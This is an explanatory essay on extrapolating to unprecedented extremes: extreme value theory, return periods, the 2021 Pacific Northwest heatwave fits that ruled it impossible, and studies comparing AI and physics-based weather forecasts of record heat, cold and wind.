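# Can data-driven models be trusted on extremes never seen in training?

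## What it means to predict an event that is not in the data

A data-driven model is a mathematical rule that people fit to past observations and then use to predict new ones. Its training range is the span of values and situations in those observations. Predicting within that range is called interpolation, and predicting for inputs or outcomes outside it is called extrapolation. Many of the predictions people want are extrapolations. Engineers want to know the height of a flood larger than any the gauge has recorded, and insurers want to know the size of a loss that comes once in 200 years. AI developers want to know how a system will behave in situations too rare or too dangerous to stage in a test.

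Coles (2001), in the standard textbook *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, gives the example of a sea wall that has to hold against every sea level of the next 100 years, when the local measurements may cover only 10. Those measurements don't directly show the highest sea level of the next 100 years, so the designer has to assume some relationship between the recorded levels and higher ones. Methods of extrapolation differ in what they assume, and most disputes about whether to trust a method are about its assumptions.

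### Records and return periods

A record-breaking event is more extreme than every value in a stated reference period, for a stated place and season. These qualifications matter because the hottest 30 April since 1990 at one weather station may be no hotter than an ordinary July day there.

Suppose that the climate is stable, so that each year's highest temperature is an independent draw from the same distribution. After n years, each of the n values is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/n, or 5% in the 20th year and 1% in the 100th. As Wergen and Krug (2010) point out in *Record-breaking temperatures reveal a warming climate*, this result doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. Adding up 1/1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on gives an expected total of about 5.2 records in the first 100 years, counting the first year as one, and about 7.5 in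 the first 1,000. The same reasoning applies to the sea wall. The highest level in 110 years is equally likely to occur in any of those years, so even without climate change there is a 91% chance (100/110) that the next century will bring a level above everything in the 10-year record.

The assumption of stability does not hold for actual temperatures. Wergen and Krug showed that steady warming raises the chance of a record by an amount proportional to the yearly warming divided by the standard deviation of the temperatures. At European stations with data from 1976 to 2005, they counted about 17 daily heat records per station in 2005 and attributed about 5 of them to warming. The effect has grown since. Fischer, Bador and colleagues (2025), in *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate*, found that all-time daily heat records on land were about four times as frequent in 2016–2024 as they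 would have been in a stable climate.

A return period describes how rare a level, called the return level, is, whether or not anyone has observed it. It is one divided by the yearly probability of exceeding that level, so a 100-year flood has a 1% chance each year and a 200-year loss has a 0.5% chance. The term "return period" misleads people into expecting regular intervals. The chance of avoiding a 100-year flood for 30 years is 0.99 to the power of 30, or 74%, so the chance of at least one during a 30-year mortgage is 26%. The US Geological Survey uses this calculation in *100-Year Flood* (2010), and also cites the history of the Embarras River in Illinois, where the gaps between "10-year floods" ranged from 4 to 28 years.

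A return level is also an estimate, and often an imprecise one. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS estimated the 100-year flood at 44,300 cubic feet per second, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,600 to 56,400. That interval accounts for uncertainty from limited data, but it assumes the chosen statistical curve is right. The real error can be larger if the curve is wrong or if a new dam or suburb upstream changes the river.

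### Forecasts, frequencies and worst cases

"Can the model predict unprecedented events?" can mean three things, and a model may do well on one and badly on the others.

Predicting such an event can mean forecasting it from the conditions just before it. In late June 2021, a forecaster in the Pacific Northwest of North America could use the measured state of the atmosphere to estimate how hot the coming days would be, without knowing whether such heat comes once a century or once in ten thousand years. Such forecasts are comparatively easy to check because the outcome is known within days, although few of the outcomes break records.

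It can also mean estimating how often events of a given size occur. The designer of the sea wall needs this estimate, and so does an insurer deciding how much capital to set aside. The estimate gives no date, and one event barely tests it. If a 1,000-year flood happens the year after publication, the estimate may be badly wrong, or it may be correct and the flood was bad luck. Checking a 200-year level directly would take many centuries of observations under unchanged conditions, so researchers rely on indirect checks, such as pooling data from many places or finding evidence of events that predate instruments.

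Finally, it can mean bounding the worst case, which requires finding a level that nature or a system will not exceed. Climate researchers look for bad cases by searching large sets of simulations, or by rerunning the most extreme simulated events with small changes to see whether they get worse. Fischer and colleagues describe such searches as a complement to return levels, useful for stress-testing flood defences and power grids. A search can show that an event worse than any on record is plausible. Failing to find a still worse one is much weaker evidence that none is possible, because the simulation may lack the mechanism that would produce it.

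In practice, a model can do one of the three without being able to do the others. A model could forecast each storm accurately three days ahead and contain no information about the storms of the next century. A curve fitted to past yearly maxima could give reliable estimates of how often extremes occur, but it could not warn of any particular one.

### Extreme value theory

The frequency question has its own mathematical theory, which concerns the tail, the part of a probability distribution that holds its rarest, most extreme values. A distribution fitted to all the daily rainfall at a site can give poor estimates for the worst day of the year, because small errors in the daily probabilities lead to larger errors in the yearly ones. Suppose the true chance of staying below some level is 99.9% on any one day, and the fitted curve puts it at 99.85%. No plot of the data would reveal the difference,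 but over 365 independent days the chance of exceeding the level is 31% under the true distribution and 42% under the fitted one. *Extreme value theory*, a set of course notes from Doss-Gollin Lab, cautions that models that best describe the centre of a process "are not necessarily suitable for describing its extremes".

Extreme value theory starts from the maxima instead. Its central result resembles the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. It concerns the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution, suitably shifted and rescaled. If the distribution of this maximum approaches a limit as the number of draws grows, the limit belongs to a single three-parameter family, whatever the original distribution was. A companion result covers exceedances, the amounts by which values pass a high threshold. Their distribution tends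 towards another family, the generalized Pareto distribution, which has the same shape parameter. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, note that the rescaled maximum has such a limit for a large majority of well-known distributions.

The family for maxima is the generalized extreme value distribution, or GEV. It gives the probability that the maximum of a block, usually a year, stays at or below a level z:

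G(z) = exp( −(1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ) )

The formula holds wherever the expression 1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ is positive. The location μ sets where typical yearly maxima lie, and the scale σ, which is always positive, sets how widely they spread. The shape ξ governs the tail, and its sign separates three kinds of behaviour:

- If ξ is negative, the distribution has a finite upper bound at μ − σ/ξ, and the model gives any value above it a probability of zero.
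- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(z − μ)/σ)). There is no upper bound, but the probability of exceeding a level falls off exponentially as the level rises.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. The probability falls only as a power of the level, so values far beyond the record remain credible.

The sign also affects how far new records exceed old ones. According to Fischer and colleagues, in a stable climate these margins tend to shrink over time when the tail has a bound, stay the same when it is exponential, and grow when it is heavy. Daily rainfall typically has a heavy tail, so new rainfall records can exceed old ones by growing margins even without climate change.

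To find the return level for a yearly exceedance probability p, set G(z) equal to 1 − p and solve for z:

z = μ + (σ/ξ) × ( (−ln(1 − p))^(−ξ) − 1 )

When ξ is zero, this becomes z = μ − σ ln(−ln(1 − p)). A hypothetical example shows how much z depends on the shape parameter ξ. Rainfall on the wettest day of the year at a site follows a GEV with μ = 50 mm and σ = 10 mm, and only ξ varies.

| Return period | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
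|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 68 mm | 73 mm | 78 mm |
| 100 years | 80 mm | 96 mm | 125 mm |
| 1,000 years | 87 mm | 119 mm | 199 mm |
| Upper bound | 100 mm | none | none |

The three curves lie within 10 mm of each other at the 10-year level, which can be checked against a few decades of data, but at the 1,000-year level the highest is more than twice the lowest. The value of ξ has to be estimated from the short record, and one exceptional year can change the estimate. Negative values of ξ deserve particular suspicion because the fitted curve then has an upper bound, which appears to give the worst case. That bound is calculated from three estimated numbers and need not correspond to any physical limit.

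Coles concedes that extrapolating to unseen levels takes "a leap of faith", even with the mathematics behind it, but argues that applications demand extrapolation and that no credible alternative exists. The theorems describe a limit as the number of observations grows, but a year has a finite number of days, many of them alike. They also assume that the process continues smoothly beyond the data. If a different kind of storm produces the largest floods and none struck during the record, the fitted tail describes the wrong kind of storm. Coles adds that a "1,000-year level" has meaning only if conditions stay as they are.

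### Flexible models and physical models

Extreme value theory restricts the tail to a three-parameter family, whereas neural networks and other flexible machine-learning models can approximate almost any relation between inputs and outputs. Training picks one by minimising the average error over the examples, and inputs outside the training range don't count towards that average. Two functions that agree on every example but differ wildly beyond them have the same average error, so it can't be used to choose between them. Rare extremes in the data also have little influence, since one record event among 10,000 examples gets one ten-thousandth of the weight. Engelke and colleagues conclude that the flexibility that helps with interpolation "results in arbitrary behavior wherever information is missing".

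A network's architecture and the way it learns determine what it predicts outside its training data, so these predictions are not entirely arbitrary. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied simple networks built from rectified linear units, a common component that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. Just outside the training range, the networks' predictions became almost exactly straight lines along any direction from the origin. The team proved this for an idealised network with two layers and observed the same behaviour across other depths and sizes. In a small demonstration in *Extrapolating from neural network models* (2020), a network learned the curve y = x² with a tiny error on its training data. Between 1 and 2, where it had no data, its predictions followed a straight line while the true curve bent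 upwards.

Such networks can extrapolate well when the true relation is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that they recover it if the training data cover all directions. Networks whose components had the right curvature also did well on some curved relations, though a quadratic component that worked in a two-layer network failed in a four-layer one. The successful networks extrapolated well because their design matched the true relation, but a low error inside the training range does not show whether a network's design matches.

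A physics-based model gets much of its structure from physical laws rather than from training data. A conventional weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into boxes and computes, step by step, how air, heat and moisture move between them. Its equations express the laws of motion and the conservation of mass and energy, which still hold on a record-breaking day. This is a good reason to expect physics-based models to extrapolate better, and evidence from weather forecasting supports it. Engelke and colleagues report that data-driven models generalise less well than physical ones to weather more extreme than any training sample, citing, among others, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

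However, the contrast is one of degree. Clouds, turbulence and the drying of soil involve processes too small or too complicated to compute directly, so modellers replace them with simplified formulas and tune the coefficients to observations. Those coefficients also have a training range, and a heatwave that dries the soil further than any before can fall outside that range. Some newer models are deliberate hybrids that keep physical equations and learn some of their parts from data. For any of these models, it is useful to ask which parts rest on laws that still hold in the extreme case and which rest on a fit to data.

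### What a run without failures can establish

Sometimes the data contain no instance of the event, as when a drug trial ends without a case of a feared side effect or a machine passes every test. Such a result can at most set an upper limit on the event's probability. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a value of p close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value is the approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, and the calculation is known as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples above 30 and warns that zero observed events do not show zero risk.

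The upper bound on the failure rate shrinks slowly as trials without a failure accumulate. After 1,000 such trials, the 95% bound is still about 3 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that a loss has less than a 1 in 200 chance of occurring in a given year would take about 600 loss-free years. The same arithmetic limits what failure-free testing can establish about software.

The 3/n bound also implicitly assumes that future trials resemble past ones. It applies only to the mix of patients, inputs or situations from which the trials came, and only to failures that the testers would have noticed. If a drug caused no observed harm in 3,000 healthy adults, the upper bound on the rate of harm for healthy adults is 1 in 1,000. The trial sets no bound for newborns, and enrolling another 3,000 adults would not change that.

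## The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave and curves fitted to past maxima

The simplest data-driven model of extreme heat is a generalized extreme value (GEV) curve fitted to the hottest day of each year. During a heatwave in late June 2021, temperatures in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada rose above the highest value that many such curves allowed.

*Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022) reports that the village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C on 29 June, a new record for Canada. Portland's airport recorded 46.7 °C, which was 5.0 °C above its old record. Seattle–Tacoma airport reached 42.2 °C against an old record of 39.4 °C, and New Westminster, near Vancouver, reached 41.4 °C against 37.6 °C. The heatwave came a month before the usual peak of summer. The University of Washington's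 *A New Paper Synthesizing Studies on the June 2021 Pacific Northwest Heat* (2025), which summarises a review of over 70 articles, reports that 156 all-time records for daily maximum temperature were tied or broken. British Columbia alone had an estimated 619 heat-related deaths.

*Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023) points out that forecast centres predicted the heat well several days ahead. The problem was with estimates of how often such heat occurs.

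### A fitted limit of 35.5 °C

Philip and colleagues followed the methods of World Weather Attribution, a group of scientists that estimates how climate change has altered the odds of recent disasters. They averaged daily maximum temperatures over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver, and took the hottest day of each year since 1950. The 2021 maximum was 39.7 °C, and the previous record was 34.0 °C.

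They first fitted a GEV to the 71 years up to 2020. To allow for climate change, they let the location parameter rise with global mean temperature and kept the scale and shape fixed. The curve fit those years very well. Its shape parameter was about −0.4, which put the upper bound at 35.5 ± 1.3 °C for the climate of 2021. The heatwave was more than 4 °C above that bound, so its probability under the curve was zero.

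A made-up example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the hottest day of the year at a station follows a GEV distribution with location 35 °C and scale 2 °C, and the temperature then reaches 44 °C one day. The table shows what four similar values of the shape parameter imply.

| Shape | 10-year level | 50-year level | Upper bound | Return period of 44 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 38.4 °C | 40.0 °C | 43.0 °C | infinite ("impossible") |
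| −0.20 | 38.6 °C | 40.4 °C | 45.0 °C | 100,000 years |
| −0.15 | 38.8 °C | 40.9 °C | 48.3 °C | 1,800 years |
| −0.10 | 39.0 °C | 41.5 °C | 55.0 °C | 400 years |

A few decades of data can't distinguish between these curves. Only the largest values in a record carry much information about the shape, and a 70-year record contains, on average, one or two values above the 50-year level. The 50-year levels for shapes of −0.25 and −0.15 differ by less than 1 °C. The absence of a 44 °C day from the record doesn't distinguish them either, because even if the true shape were −0.15, the chance of seeing no such day in 71 years would be 96%. When Philip and colleagues fitted the real data with 2021 included, the 95% confidence interval for the shape ran from −0.5 to 0.0. In the made-up example, a shape of −0.5 puts the upper bound at 39 °C, and a shape of 0 gives no upper bound.

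### Putting the event into the fit

Philip and colleagues tried two other fits. In one, they still left the 2021 temperature out of the data but rejected every curve with an upper bound below it. The shape parameter rose to about −0.2, the fit to the earlier years became noticeably worse, and the return period was still at least 10,000 years. In the other, they included 2021 as an ordinary data point and got a return period of about 1,000 years, with a lower confidence limit of 100 years. They found none of the three fits fully satisfying and adopted the one that included 2021. The same approach gave return periods of 700 years for Portland and 300 for Seattle, with lower limits of 70 and 40.

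Including the 2021 heatwave in the fit guarantees that the event will be possible under the fitted curve. The fitting procedure has to discard any curve with an upper bound below an observed value, however well it describes the other years, so the heatwave can no longer be used to test the curve.

Including the event can also make such heat look too common, because researchers chose this place and year for their heat. World Weather Attribution normally leaves the event out for that reason. Philip and colleagues thought the problem was smaller here because they had drawn the study area by population and terrain, but they had still chosen the general region for its exceptional heat. Miralles and Davison (2023), in *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution*, treat the timing of an analysis and the choice of area as two sources of this bias. Philip and colleagues acknowledge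 that leaving the event out may instead make the estimated return period too long.

### Why the curve gave a probability of zero

The best-supported explanation is that the record was too short. McKinnon and Simpson (2022), in *How Unexpected Was the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave?*, tested this with 50 climate-model simulations of 1850–2020. They found 351 locations with temperature statistics like the Pacific Northwest's and at least one extremely hot anomaly. For each location, they fitted a GEV to 71 years of data that excluded the most extreme event, usually the years just before it. An event of that size had a true probability of roughly 1 in 8,550 per year, but the fitted curve gave it zero probability at 64% of the locations.

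The GEV had passed a standard statistical test of fit at 350 of the 351 locations, so checking its fit to the earlier years didn't show that it would fail. McKinnon and Simpson had removed the simulated warming trend beforehand, so a badly modelled trend can't explain the failures.

Zeder, Sippel and Fischer (2023), in *Are return period estimates from observational records reliable for low-likelihood heatwave events?*, found a systematic error of the same kind. They fitted GEVs to short stretches of climate simulations and compared the results with fits to all the simulations combined. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, tended to underestimate the shape parameter and therefore overestimate return periods. Bayesian fitting reduced the bias. According to the slides for the same talk, *A systematic evaluation of return period estimates from short observational records*, the bias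 disappears in larger samples, and estimates are also biased when the fit includes the extreme event.

Another explanation is that the curve could shift with global warming but had a fixed width and shape, so it would be too low at the top if the hottest days were warming faster than ordinary summer days. Dry soil could have this effect, because less of the sun's energy goes into evaporating water. In station data from before 2021, McKinnon and Simpson found that the 95th percentile of daily temperatures had risen more than the median at 43 of 69 stations, but the differences were not statistically significant. Their climate model does project an extra increase in the most extreme heat during this century.

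Warming alone does not explain the margin over the old record. Philip and colleagues estimated from observations that warming added 3.1 °C to the event. Without it, the regional figure would have been 36.6 °C, still 2.6 °C above that record. Warming can also worsen the short-record problem, since Zeder and colleagues found the largest bias in periods of rapid change.

The heatwave may instead have come from a combination of causes absent from the earlier record. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes a strong ridge of high pressure, reinforced by heat released in a cyclone over the North Pacific. Under the ridge, clear skies let in the midsummer sun, sinking air warmed as it was compressed, and winds from the land kept cool ocean air away. Zhang, Risser and colleagues add that an unusual atmospheric river, a long band of very moist air, had already warmed the air over the Pacific. They also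 cite a study by Bercos-Hickey and colleagues in which the GEV no longer fitted the data well at many stations once 2021 was included. This may mean that 2021 came from a different distribution, but adding a value chosen for being extreme to a short record tends to worsen the fit even if the distribution is the same.

There is also evidence that the event belonged to the region's normal climate. Past heatwaves had similar ingredients, but several of those ingredients were much stronger in 2021. Lucarini, Galfi and Riboldi (2022), in *Typicality of the 2021 Western North America Summer Heatwave*, used long climate simulations and concluded that natural variability could on rare occasions produce such an event, and that climate change had made it far more likely.

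Daily temperatures support the same conclusion. Summer temperatures near the coast are skewed, with occasional days far hotter than the average. McKinnon and Simpson measured this skewness without the 2021 data and found that it predicted well which stations would have the largest anomalies that year, relative to their normal variability (a correlation of 0.76). For Portland, *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* reports a heavy-tailed distribution and a return period of 300 to 1,000 years. A curve fitted only to yearly maxima does not use most of these daily data.

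Researchers are studying this heatwave because it was so extreme. Philip and colleagues estimated that the world's land contains about 60 areas as large as the one affected. If each has such a heatwave once in 1,000 years on average, one will happen somewhere about every 15 years. McKinnon and Simpson likewise considered "bad luck" the most likely explanation unless similar events recur.

Selection explains why a rare event turned up somewhere, but it can't justify a curve that gave the event a probability of zero, since its probability in any of 60 areas would then also be zero. Even allowing for selection, the event would still have been unlikely if it was as rare as McKinnon and Simpson estimated with their climate model. They found that the largest station anomalies occur about once in 100,000 years, which by the same rough count means once in 1,700 years somewhere on land.

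Researchers still disagree about how rare the heatwave was. In the studies that the University of Washington summarises, estimates of its return period range from 200 to 1,000 years using historical data and from 56 to 100,000 years using climate models.

### Borrowing data from neighbouring stations

One way to lengthen a short record is to pool it with others nearby, which statisticians call trading space for time. Risser, Zhang and Wehner (2024), in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*, tested this on 7,992 weather stations with data from 1901 to 2022. They withheld about 1,540 yearly maxima that were far above the usual ones at their stations, fitted four models to the rest, and checked whether the withheld temperatures lay below each model's upper bound. The table gives the share of withheld maxima that had at least a 90% probability of lying below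 the bound under each model, and the same probability for the 38.0 °C reached in 2021 at a station near Nanaimo, British Columbia.

| Model | Events very likely below the bound | Nanaimo, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Each station alone, with a greenhouse gas trend | 16.2% | 0.10 |
| Each station alone, with El Niño, drought and other influences added | 11.8% | 0.06 |
| The same influences, with parameters that vary smoothly between stations | 93.9% | 1.00 |
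| As above, and allowing for heatwaves that hit several stations at once | 85.7% | 1.00 |

Adding physical influences without pooling data across stations made the results worse, because each station had too few data to estimate the extra parameters. Pooling made most of the "impossible" temperatures possible. In a separate analysis of the US Pacific Northwest that used no data from 2021, Zhang, Risser and colleagues estimated upper bounds that exceeded more than 96% of that year's station highs.

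These results show that pooling gives higher bounds, but not that it gives correct frequencies, since a model with no upper bound would always pass the same test. The simplest model did best on a standard score of fit to the data that had not been withheld. The pooled models predicted the withheld events better, but Risser and colleagues had selected all of those events for being extreme. Performance also varied by region. In Australia, the most complex model's best estimate of the bound was above only half of the events, although only six stations there had such events.

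Pooling assumes that nearby places have similar tails after allowing for differences such as elevation. It can mislead where a coast or mountain range separates two climates. If researchers treat slightly different sites as one long record, the most extreme site can dominate the estimate. A more basic limit is that neighbouring stations share the same weather, so seventy years of records at 400 stations provide far fewer than 28,000 independent years of data. If no heatwave of a certain kind struck the region in that time, none of the stations recorded one.

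Newer models keep some of these assumptions. *A spatio-temporal statistical framework for heatwave attribution under climate change* (Gasser, Segers and Ragone, 2026) models how heatwaves spread across a region and persist from day to day. It lets the location and scale parameters change with the climate but holds the shape parameter at each place constant over time.

### Methods with an explicit extrapolation assumption

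Engelke and colleagues survey methods that extrapolate under explicit assumptions. Some of these methods predict the effect of extreme inputs, such as a temperature higher than any in the data.

Engression, which Shen and Meinshausen introduced in 2024, assumes that random noise acts on the input before the unknown function does, so the outcome is f(X + ε) rather than f(X) + ε. Suppose the highest temperature in the data is 40 °C, but some of the places recorded at 40 °C were really at 41 °C because of local variation. The spread of outcomes at 40 °C then contains information about the function at 41 °C. If the noise is instead measurement error in the outcome, the spread contains no such information and the method gives misleading results. Even when the assumption holds, the data determine the function only as far beyond 40 °C as the noise reaches.

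Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) assume that the function being estimated changes no faster outside the data than inside. If crop losses never rose by more than 2 percentage points per degree in the data, then a day 3 °C hotter than any on record can add at most 6 points. The range of possible values widens with distance from the data. The assumption fails if the function has a threshold just beyond the data, such as a temperature at which the crop dies.

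Buriticá and Engelke (2024) proposed another method, called progression. It converts the input and the outcome to a common scale. According to extreme value theory, the typical outcome on this scale is close to a straight-line function of the input when the input is large. The method fits that line to the largest observations and extends it beyond them. The error stays limited only up to a distance that depends on the sample size, and the line will be wrong if the relationship changes further out.

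Extreme quantile regression is the corresponding approach for extreme outcomes, such as the heatwave itself. A machine-learning model first estimates a moderately high level for the given conditions, for example the temperature that 5% of days exceed. A generalized Pareto distribution, the standard curve for exceedances of a high threshold, then extends the estimate to rarer levels. The machine-learning model can use many predictors, but the extension still depends on a shape parameter that must now be estimated for each set of conditions from the few values above the threshold.

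Conformal prediction uses past errors to build prediction intervals with a guaranteed error rate. It doesn't assume a particular distribution, but it can't go far beyond the data. With 71 past cases, it can't guarantee an error rate below 1 in 72. Engelke and colleagues describe a version that reaches lower error rates by fitting a generalized Pareto tail to the past errors, so its guarantee depends on that tail being right.

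## AI weather forecasts of record heat, cold and wind

Physics-based models long produced all the leading weather forecasts for the coming days. Since 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have matched or beaten them on most standard measures, using a small fraction of the computing power. Record-breaking weather tests whether these networks can also predict values absent from their training data.

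Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, a reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. It gives temperature, wind and other variables for each cell of a global grid. During training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state a few hours later. The training procedure compares that prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error, usually the squared error averaged over places, times and variables. The network contains only these fitted parameters, with no equations of motion. To make a forecast, the operator gives the network the current state and then feeds each prediction back in as the next input. A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps.

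### A test on 249,000 records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, preprint August 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues ran the most extensive test on records so far. For every land cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any more extreme value in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat, 32,991 cold and 53,345 wind records. Across 244,450 cells and two times of day, about 1 in 1,100 temperature values that year was a heat record. These records are far from independent, since one heatwave can set them in thousands of neighbouring cells. Many were also harmless, since an unusually mild January day can count as a heat record.

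The AI models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. The physics-based model was HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). All four issue deterministic forecasts, which give a single value for each place and time.

Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three AI models predicted wind more accurately. For record heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The pattern was the same in 2018 and across seasons and climate zones.

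The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme the records were. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin over the old record. HRES had a nearly constant error for cold records and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind. Zhang and colleagues inferred that the AI models have a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, because they interpolate between past weather patterns. Tandon (2026) reported in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that Erich Fischer, one of the team, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physical models too quickly.

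Scoring forecasts only on events that turned out extreme rewards overprediction, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who predicts a record every day will do well on such a test because it leaves out the days without records. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this and ran checks that count false alarms. They compared precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, with recall, the share of actual records that a model forecast. HRES had the higher precision at any given level of recall. They also compared errors in only the cases where both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not a record occurred. HRES again had the smaller errors, though on a much smaller set of events.

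### Why average-error training mutes extremes

Two papers from October 2026 dispute that the growing errors show a failure to extrapolate: Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*. Their objection starts from the training target. Small uncertainties in today's atmosphere grow into a range of possible futures, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of that range. The average is less extreme than the most extreme futures in the range, so even a perfect forecast of it will, on average, understate how extreme the weather was in cases selected because they turned out extreme.

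An example shows the size of the effect. If temperature is measured in standard deviations from normal and today's conditions determine 80% of its variance, the outcome is Y = S + N, where S is the predictable part with variance 0.8 and N is independent noise with variance 0.2. If both follow a bell curve, the ideal forecast, S, averages 0.8y across all cases with outcome y.

| Outcome | Average of the ideal forecasts | Shortfall |
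|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The shortfall arises because an outcome of 3 or 4 usually includes some upward noise that no forecast could have predicted. It grows linearly, as the AI models' errors did, even though this forecast has no cap and always extrapolates. The forecast is also unbiased in the sense that matters to a user. On days when it predicts 2.4, for example, the outcome averages 2.4. But it exceeds 3 only about 30% as often as the outcome does, so it will also predict too few records. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, for given forecast information, an ideal average forecast underestimates outcomes above any threshold, and that raising the threshold can't shrink the shortfall.

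Zhang and colleagues' data give another reason to doubt the soft cap. GraphCast's developers fine-tuned its operational version on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year 2020. This version still underestimated the records set in 2020, and its underestimates were larger for records broken by a wider margin. Because its training data included those events, extrapolation can't be the whole explanation.

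However, the averaging argument does not explain why HRES did better. Wessel and colleagues say that selecting observed records favours a single physical run because it isn't pulled towards the average. But a single run has no such advantage in the example above. An ideal single run would be S plus noise unrelated to the noise that made the outcome extreme. When the outcome is 3, these runs also average 2.4, but their extra scatter makes their typical error larger, at 0.85 against 0.72 for the averaged forecast. They would predict more of the records, but only by raising more false alarms.

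Something else must therefore explain HRES's smaller errors. HRES may have had better information about the coming extremes, or the AI models may have fallen short of the ideal average, which could reflect a real failure to extrapolate. HRES may also have exaggerated extremes, or its forecasts may have been compared with more favourable reference data.

### Misses, false alarms and the choice of score

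Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested whether HRES exaggerates. Zhongwei Zhang, one of the four authors, was also lead author of the original study. They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on records set in 2022, a year none of the three AI models was trained on, and used the same reference data for every model. The table pools forecasts from one to ten days ahead. "Ratio" is the number of records forecast divided by the number observed.

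| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false alarms among forecast records | Heat: ratio | Wind: missed | Wind: false alarms among forecast records | Wind: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

HRES forecast 50% more heat records than occurred, which helps it on a test that includes only records that occurred. It did not over-forecast wind or cold records (the ratio of forecast to observed cold records was 0.95), so over-forecasting can explain at most part of its advantage.

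The ranking depended on the score. HRES did best when errors were measured only on observed records, as in the original study. All three AI models beat HRES at longer lead times on a squared error that concentrates on values beyond the old record but includes false alarms. That score is also biased, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, and it favours models trained on squared error. When Biegert and colleagues separated information from calibration, they found all the models contained roughly the same information about coming records, though Pangu-Weather had somewhat less. Most of the differences in score came from how often and how strongly the models predicted extremes.

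*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical recalibration to every model before scoring it. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, including at record thresholds. The recalibration was fitted to the same data used for scoring, so this result shows the forecasts' potential skill rather than the skill a forecaster would have achieved at the time.

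### The effect of the reference data

No instrument measures the temperature of every grid cell, so researchers check forecasts against a reference that is partly model output. One such reference, ERA5, comes from an older version of ECMWF's physical model with a resolution of about 31 km. The main alternative is the analysis from which HRES starts each forecast, which comes from a newer version at about 9 km. The two often disagree about records. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

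In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against its own analysis. This common convention is meant to avoid penalising a model for systematic differences between the two datasets. But they had also used ERA5 to identify the records, and the HRES analysis was slightly less extreme at those places and times, so HRES had an easier target.

Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 test on a coarser grid, defining records against 1979–2019. In this setup, they changed only the reference. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of two-day forecasts for records selected using ERA5. The AI columns give the range across GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi.

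| Records | HRES, against ERA5 | AI models, against ERA5 | HRES, against HRES analysis | AI models, against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42–1.48 | 0.87 | 1.40–1.49 |
| Cold (°C) | 2.51 | 1.91–2.26 | 1.25 | 1.69–1.70 |
| Wind (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.50–1.60 | 1.16 | 1.43–1.53 |

For heat and cold, every AI model beat HRES when forecasts were scored against ERA5, but HRES beat them all when the reference was HRES's own analysis. By convention, each kind of model is scored against its own reference, which gives HRES a clear win for heat, with an error of 0.87 against 1.42–1.48 for the AI models. The ranking also reversed in ordinary weather, so the effect isn't specific to extremes. For heat, it persisted even when the team kept only cases in which both models forecast a record. The original study's forecast-based check therefore can't settle which kind of model is better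 either, since its result may also depend on the reference.

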